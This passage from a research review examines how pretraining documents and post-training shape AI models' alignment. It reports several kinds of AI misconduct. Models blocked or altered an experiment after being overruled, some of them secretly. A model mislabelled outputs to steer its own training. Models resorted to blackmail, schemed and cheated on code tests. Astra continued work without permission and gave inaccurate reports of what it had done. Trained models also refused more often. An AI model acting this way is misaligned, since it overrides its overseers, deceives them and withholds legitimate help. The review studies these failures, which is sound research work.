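If the rate is 10% with neither documents nor conversations, 20% with documents only, 15% with conversations only and 40% with both, the result is 15 points, because adding the two separate effects would give a rate of only 25%. The result would be zero if the effects just added together. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were not statistically significant. The Llama model showed a strong effect for American values but none for affordability. Each result came from a single training run, and the researchers did not have all the original data or scoring code.

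Baines and colleagues found a much clearer effect in an experiment of their own. In an invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, which sets rules about qualifications and gives priority to crews that have had less work, or it can choose the cheapest crew. They trained two copies of a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of documents, which described an AI that follows the charter for one copy and an AI that chooses the cheapest crew for the other. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which the two principles always led to the same choice. When the principles conflicted in new cases, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

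Replacing just 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite principle overturned this result. The rates fell to 13% for the charter and 46% for the cheapest crew, though in conversation the first copy still endorsed the charter about as readily as before. As in the Bayesian model, the prior had determined the outcome only because the original fine-tuning examples did not. This means a developer can overcome a bad prior with few examples, but a large post-training dataset will probably contain some mistaken examples, and a few of these can override a good prior.

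Documents gave more protection in the agentic misalignment tests. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on conversations and varied the share that contradicted the spec. With the documents, the misalignment rate was 6% when no conversations contradicted the spec. When 2% did, the rate was 31% with the documents and 65% without them. When 20% did, the model with the documents misbehaved as often as it had before any of this training.

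A model also has to apply principles in cases that nobody demonstrated. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven rules and tested them on the other two. Documents about the whole charter raised the use of those two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The improvement was smaller when the documents described the two rules without worked examples. In another experiment with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some rules made the models less likely to use the others, even though the documents had covered all of them.

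The type of post-training also mattered. In a Gemma model that answered without reasoning first, documents about the charter made a difference of 34 points after supervised fine-tuning and 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous cases. A version of the model that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. This may help explain why OpenAI's documents had so little effect on its reasoning model. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods than the published ones they could copy.

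In an informal study, Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted both methods to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of good traits, and had more success with chat data than with documents. The chat data consisted of single exchanges in which Gemini gave difficult advice. The team then tested the model in quite different situations, such as acting as an agent whose autonomy is under threat, or as a therapist whose client tries to get it to confirm delusions. Chat data alone improved behaviour on every alignment test. Documents helped on most of them, often adding to the gains from chat data, but the team spent many weeks getting them to work and frequently damaged the model's capabilities in the process. Its first models trained on documents could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

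Although Google DeepMind was also assessing its own model and followed Anthropic's methods closely, its results support the finding that training a model on chat about other people's problems can change how it acts as an agent. Behaviour learned from chat data can also generalise too far. When Google DeepMind trained Gemini to ask for clarification of vague requests, it started asking for clarification of questions such as "What is 1+1?"

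### Newer Claude models

Anthropic states that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment test, never resorting to blackmail. This is a large improvement on Opus 4, but the company is reporting on its own models with a test it has studied closely. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on near-copies of the test, so its score is little evidence of generalisation. Later models' pretraining data may also have included descriptions of the test. Kutasov and colleagues ruled this out in their own experiments by using older models.

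New scenarios are a better check. Lynch and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, looked for situations in which recent models would misbehave as agents. In one, an AI company's research agent has objected that an experiment could harm another model's welfare, and its managers have overruled it. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, Opus 4.8 in five and Opus 4.7 in two. The Claude models always told the team what they had done, while Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of its 20 runs.

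In another experiment, models had to judge whether an AI had obeyed its operator. The AI had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments designed to distress other AI systems, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when told that developers would use examples labelled "non-compliant" to discourage similar behaviour in future models. It did so only 3% of the time when told that developers would instead discourage whatever it labelled "compliant". The model evidently chose labels partly for their effect on training.

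These failures resemble overconfident moral judgment more than the self-preservation of machines in science fiction. If training on ethical principles contributed to them, later training can shape what a model does in unfamiliar situations in ways its developers did not intend. Lynch and colleagues did not test this explanation, and models from other companies also interfered with the experiment. The researchers also searched for scenarios in which particular models would fail, and chose labelling examples about issues Claude tends to care about, so the rates don't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use.

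## OpenAI's reinforcement learning on beneficial traits

Researchers studying emergent misalignment found that a model that learns one kind of bad behaviour can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that good behaviour also spreads. If so, developers don't have to foresee every dangerous situation, and training after pretraining can achieve much more than the ceiling argument implies. Their experiment is probably the strongest evidence so far against a low ceiling, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on pretraining.

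### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

The researchers had a language model write realistic conversations, each time giving it a description of one of 15 traits and one of 12 domains. The domains included health, law, education, creative writing and national security. Some traits, such as truthfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), are familiar from AI safety. Others are closer to good professional habits, such as planning for what could go wrong and protecting the weaker party when one person has power over another.

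In one conversation, a warehouse director wants the status lights on the robots to look brighter before important visitors arrive in 50 minutes. That would require new firmware on 620 robots, most of which are in the middle of a task. Each conversation came with a rubric listing what a good response should do and avoid. This one rewarded a response that chose the least risky option, set conditions for abandoning the update and stated the remaining risk plainly.

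These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on the standard mixture. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the baseline scored 40.6 out of 100 and the model trained on beneficial traits scored 60.7. The baseline evidently behaved well some of the time, so there was already good behaviour for training to reward.

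### Results on independent evaluations

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tested the trained model on 53 evaluations that other people or teams had built independently of the training data. The evaluations covered deception, scheming, cheating on programming tasks, health advice and many other topics. The model did better than the baseline on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model was significantly worse on three evaluations.

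The model also became more honest about its use of tools, although training on the added conversations had not rewarded good behaviour with tools. The researchers found no loss of general ability. Scores rose by 4.7 points on graduate-level science and 7.1 points on software engineering.

In the clearest test of generalisation, the beneficial-trait conversations were all about health and again made up 5% of the data. The model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. The average gain was 11.3 points. On programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6 to 40.0. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 59.5 to 66.3. Its score on a test of general misalignment rose from 84.0 to 87.7, but the change was not significant.

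In the reverse experiment, the researchers left all health and science conversations out of the 5%, and the model still improved on health evaluations by about as much as before. So the gains don't depend on training on the subjects that the evaluations cover.

The improvements depend on what the training rewards. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and for following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar at Anthropic, where training on conversations about ethical dilemmas helped little until Claude rewrote the responses to follow its constitution.

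### Refusals, realistic tests and remaining failures

Some of the improvement comes from refusing more often. The trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chat, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. The trained model scored perfectly on an evaluation of unhealthy emotional reliance on the assistant, but refused in 40% of cases, while the baseline refused in 7%.

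To see how much refusals mattered, the researchers compared the models only on cases where neither refused. The trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11 points, but seven of the 20 measured the trained traits directly. Without those seven, the average gain is about 6 points. The two models scored about the same on the tests of scheming and of deceptive reasoning. This comparison may understate the improvement, since refusing could have been the right response in some of the excluded cases.

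A model might also score better by learning to recognise when someone is testing it. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which should be harder to recognise as tests. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points. The average across all 53 was 9.1, which implies about 11.5 on the other 37. Part of the improvement may be specific to artificial tests, or the baseline may already have done well in real conversations and had less room to improve.

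The trained model still failed often. It misbehaved in 67.8% of cases in a test of deceptive tool use, compared with 91.3% for the baseline, and in 39.4% of cases in a test of scheming, compared with 68.0%. These tests are designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. But they show that good behaviour can spread widely without becoming reliable, and in rare, dangerous situations reliability matters more than average behaviour. The paper's margins of error reflect differences between test questions, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if OpenAI repeated the training.

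### Resistance to bad instructions and harmful training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the good behaviour was hard to undo. Before each conversation, they instructed the model to be a particular kind of adviser. They then averaged its scores over five evaluations of health and mental health.

| Instruction | Baseline | Trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 45.5 |
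| Give misleading medical advice | 14.4 | 33.6 |
| Give forbidden mental health responses | 18.4 | 42.3 |
| Give careful medical advice | 48.3 | 54.8 |

The harmful instructions lowered the trained model's scores much less than the other model's, while the helpful one raised both models' scores by about nine points, so the training had not just made the model less responsive to instructions. But the researchers used a few fixed instructions and did not search for ones that would defeat the trained model. Wolf and colleagues' theorem concerns the worst possible prompt, so this experiment barely tests it.

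For the second test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. They compared the model trained on beneficial traits with one that had not yet had any of this reinforcement learning.

| Evaluation | Points lost without reinforcement learning | Points lost after beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health advice) | 35 | 31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 30 | 21 |
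| General misalignment | 36 | 8 |
| Questions about alignment | 46 | 7 |
| Following OpenAI's rules of conduct | 27 | 16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, as intended, but they differed in how far the damage spread to other subjects. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that pretraining on documents about good AI did not consistently protect against the same kind of harmful data.

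This seems to count against elasticity, the idea that a fine-tuned model readily returns to its pretrained behaviour. But the comparison can't show that training on good traits caused the resistance, because the other model also lacked the 95% of the reinforcement learning that used ordinary data. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. OpenAI could test this fairly simply by fine-tuning the original baseline, which had an equal amount of reinforcement learning, on the same bad medical advice. If the baseline resisted equally well, there would be no reason to credit the resistance to training on good traits in particular.

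### Do good traits go together?

The researchers' explanation is that a model's behaviour on many different evaluations depends on a few broad traits. If so, a model that becomes more honest about medicine may also become more honest about code. Before the training experiment, they looked for signs of such traits by comparing the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations.

The researchers ranked the models on each evaluation and calculated Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of evaluations. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and $-1$ if one reverses the other. The average was 0.107. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random, 95% of the averages fell between $-0.019$ and 0.029, so the observed average is unlikely to be due to chance, but the correlation is still very weak. If one model beats another on one evaluation, it has about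 a 54% chance of beating it on a second, compared with 50% if the evaluations were unrelated.

They also used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This first component accounted for 28.2% of the variation. That figure is less impressive than it looks beside the correlation of 0.107, because with so few models even unrelated scores produce a sizeable first component. In the shuffled data, it usually accounted for between 15.3% and 20.8%.

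More capable models might do better on many alignment evaluations because they know more and make fewer mistakes. When the researchers adjusted for general ability, the average correlation fell to 0.063, but the first component still accounted for 28.8% of the variation. A component calculated from all but one evaluation also predicted how models would rank on the remaining one, with an average correlation of 0.288, or 0.165 after the adjustment.

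Alignment evaluations seem to have something in common, but most of the variation in their scores is not shared. The common part may not be a trait, because all 13 models came from one company, which kept changing its training methods as it released them. A new method that improved both honesty and resistance to manipulation would make the two scores rise together in every later model, even if the two behaviors depended on separate things inside the model. Jagadeesh and colleagues limit their conclusion to this set of models.

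The health-only experiment is better evidence for shared traits because the researchers changed one thing and others changed with it. But the low correlations are a reason not to expect every good trait to follow from any other.

### Two readings of the result

One reading is that post-training can generalise widely by itself, since a small amount of reinforcement learning in one subject improved behaviour in others without any change to OpenAI's pretraining data. If so, the limit of generalisation is much higher than Claude 4's blackmail or Tice and colleagues' results might suggest, and developers can raise it further by choosing better situations and rewards.

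The other reading is that the training's effects spread because pretraining had already linked these traits. In human writing, a doctor who admits uncertainty is probably also someone who wouldn't fake a test result. Reinforcement learning on health would then strengthen a character who is honest about everything, as the persona selection model predicts. Jagadeesh and colleagues similarly suggest that pretraining may teach a model its personas, that brief fine-tuning may bring one out only shallowly, and that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits may entrench it.

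A general honesty feature could connect health and coding in the same way as the general feature for harmful speakers in the earlier linear model. If pretraining had instead produced a separate honesty feature for each subject, training such a linear model on health would not change its honesty about code.

Some of the connection between these traits must come from pretraining, so the first reading can't be right in its extreme form. A network with random weights would not learn from health conversations to stop cheating on code, because it would know nothing about either. The disagreement is about how much the connection depends on the particular documents in the corpus. If almost any large collection of human writing ties these traits together, generalisation still depends on pretraining, but this puts little practical limit on what developers can do afterwards. If the connections are fragile,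 or if pretraining also ties good traits to bad ones, the limit could be serious.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to change how traits are connected in the pretraining data and keep the later training the same. They could pretrain two models on corpora with equal amounts of honest and dishonest behaviour in medicine and in programming. In the first corpus, the same people would be honest in both fields, while in the second, honesty in one field would be unrelated to honesty in the other. Both models would then have the same reinforcement learning on health conversations. If cheating on code fell equally in both models, the connection would come from post-training. If it fell only in the first model, the connection would come from pretraining. If it fell in both but less in the second, the difference would show how much each stage contributed.

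Rewriting a whole corpus this way would be extremely difficult. A more practical version could use invented professions and rules, described in machine-written documents, much as Baines and colleagues did with their trading voyages. The researchers would also need to check that both models could recognise honest behaviour equally well in each subject. Otherwise the second model might fail to improve because it had learned less about honesty in programming. Askin and colleagues came closest to this design in their experiment with an artificial language, but they studied how a bad answer spread after supervised fine-tuning, and the influence of pretraining depended on the task.

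The paper's limitations also affect the first reading. Jagadeesh and colleagues concede that the evaluations may be less unfamiliar than they look, because tests of cheating on code and of truthful medical advice could both depend on honesty. In Herd's analogy, the subject is a very different fork, but recognising it may take the same skill. The researchers regard this as both a limitation and part of their hypothesis. They also call for longer harmful fine-tuning, stronger attacks and tests on other families of models, and warn that a method for entrenching good personas could also entrench bad ones.

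### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's recent models show that some of these traits remain hard to secure in practice. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, 2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, though it had become less inclined to slack on difficult tasks. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further reinforcement learning. On 17 November the company announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to those of the earlier GPT-6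 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but the new model more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI said it was investigating why (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*, 2026). These reports don't establish whether GPT-6.1's problems came from a bad prior from pretraining, rewards for finishing tasks, gaps in the safety training, or something else. If OpenAI did keep the base model, it presumably expected later training to correct the problems, but that isn't evidence that such training could.
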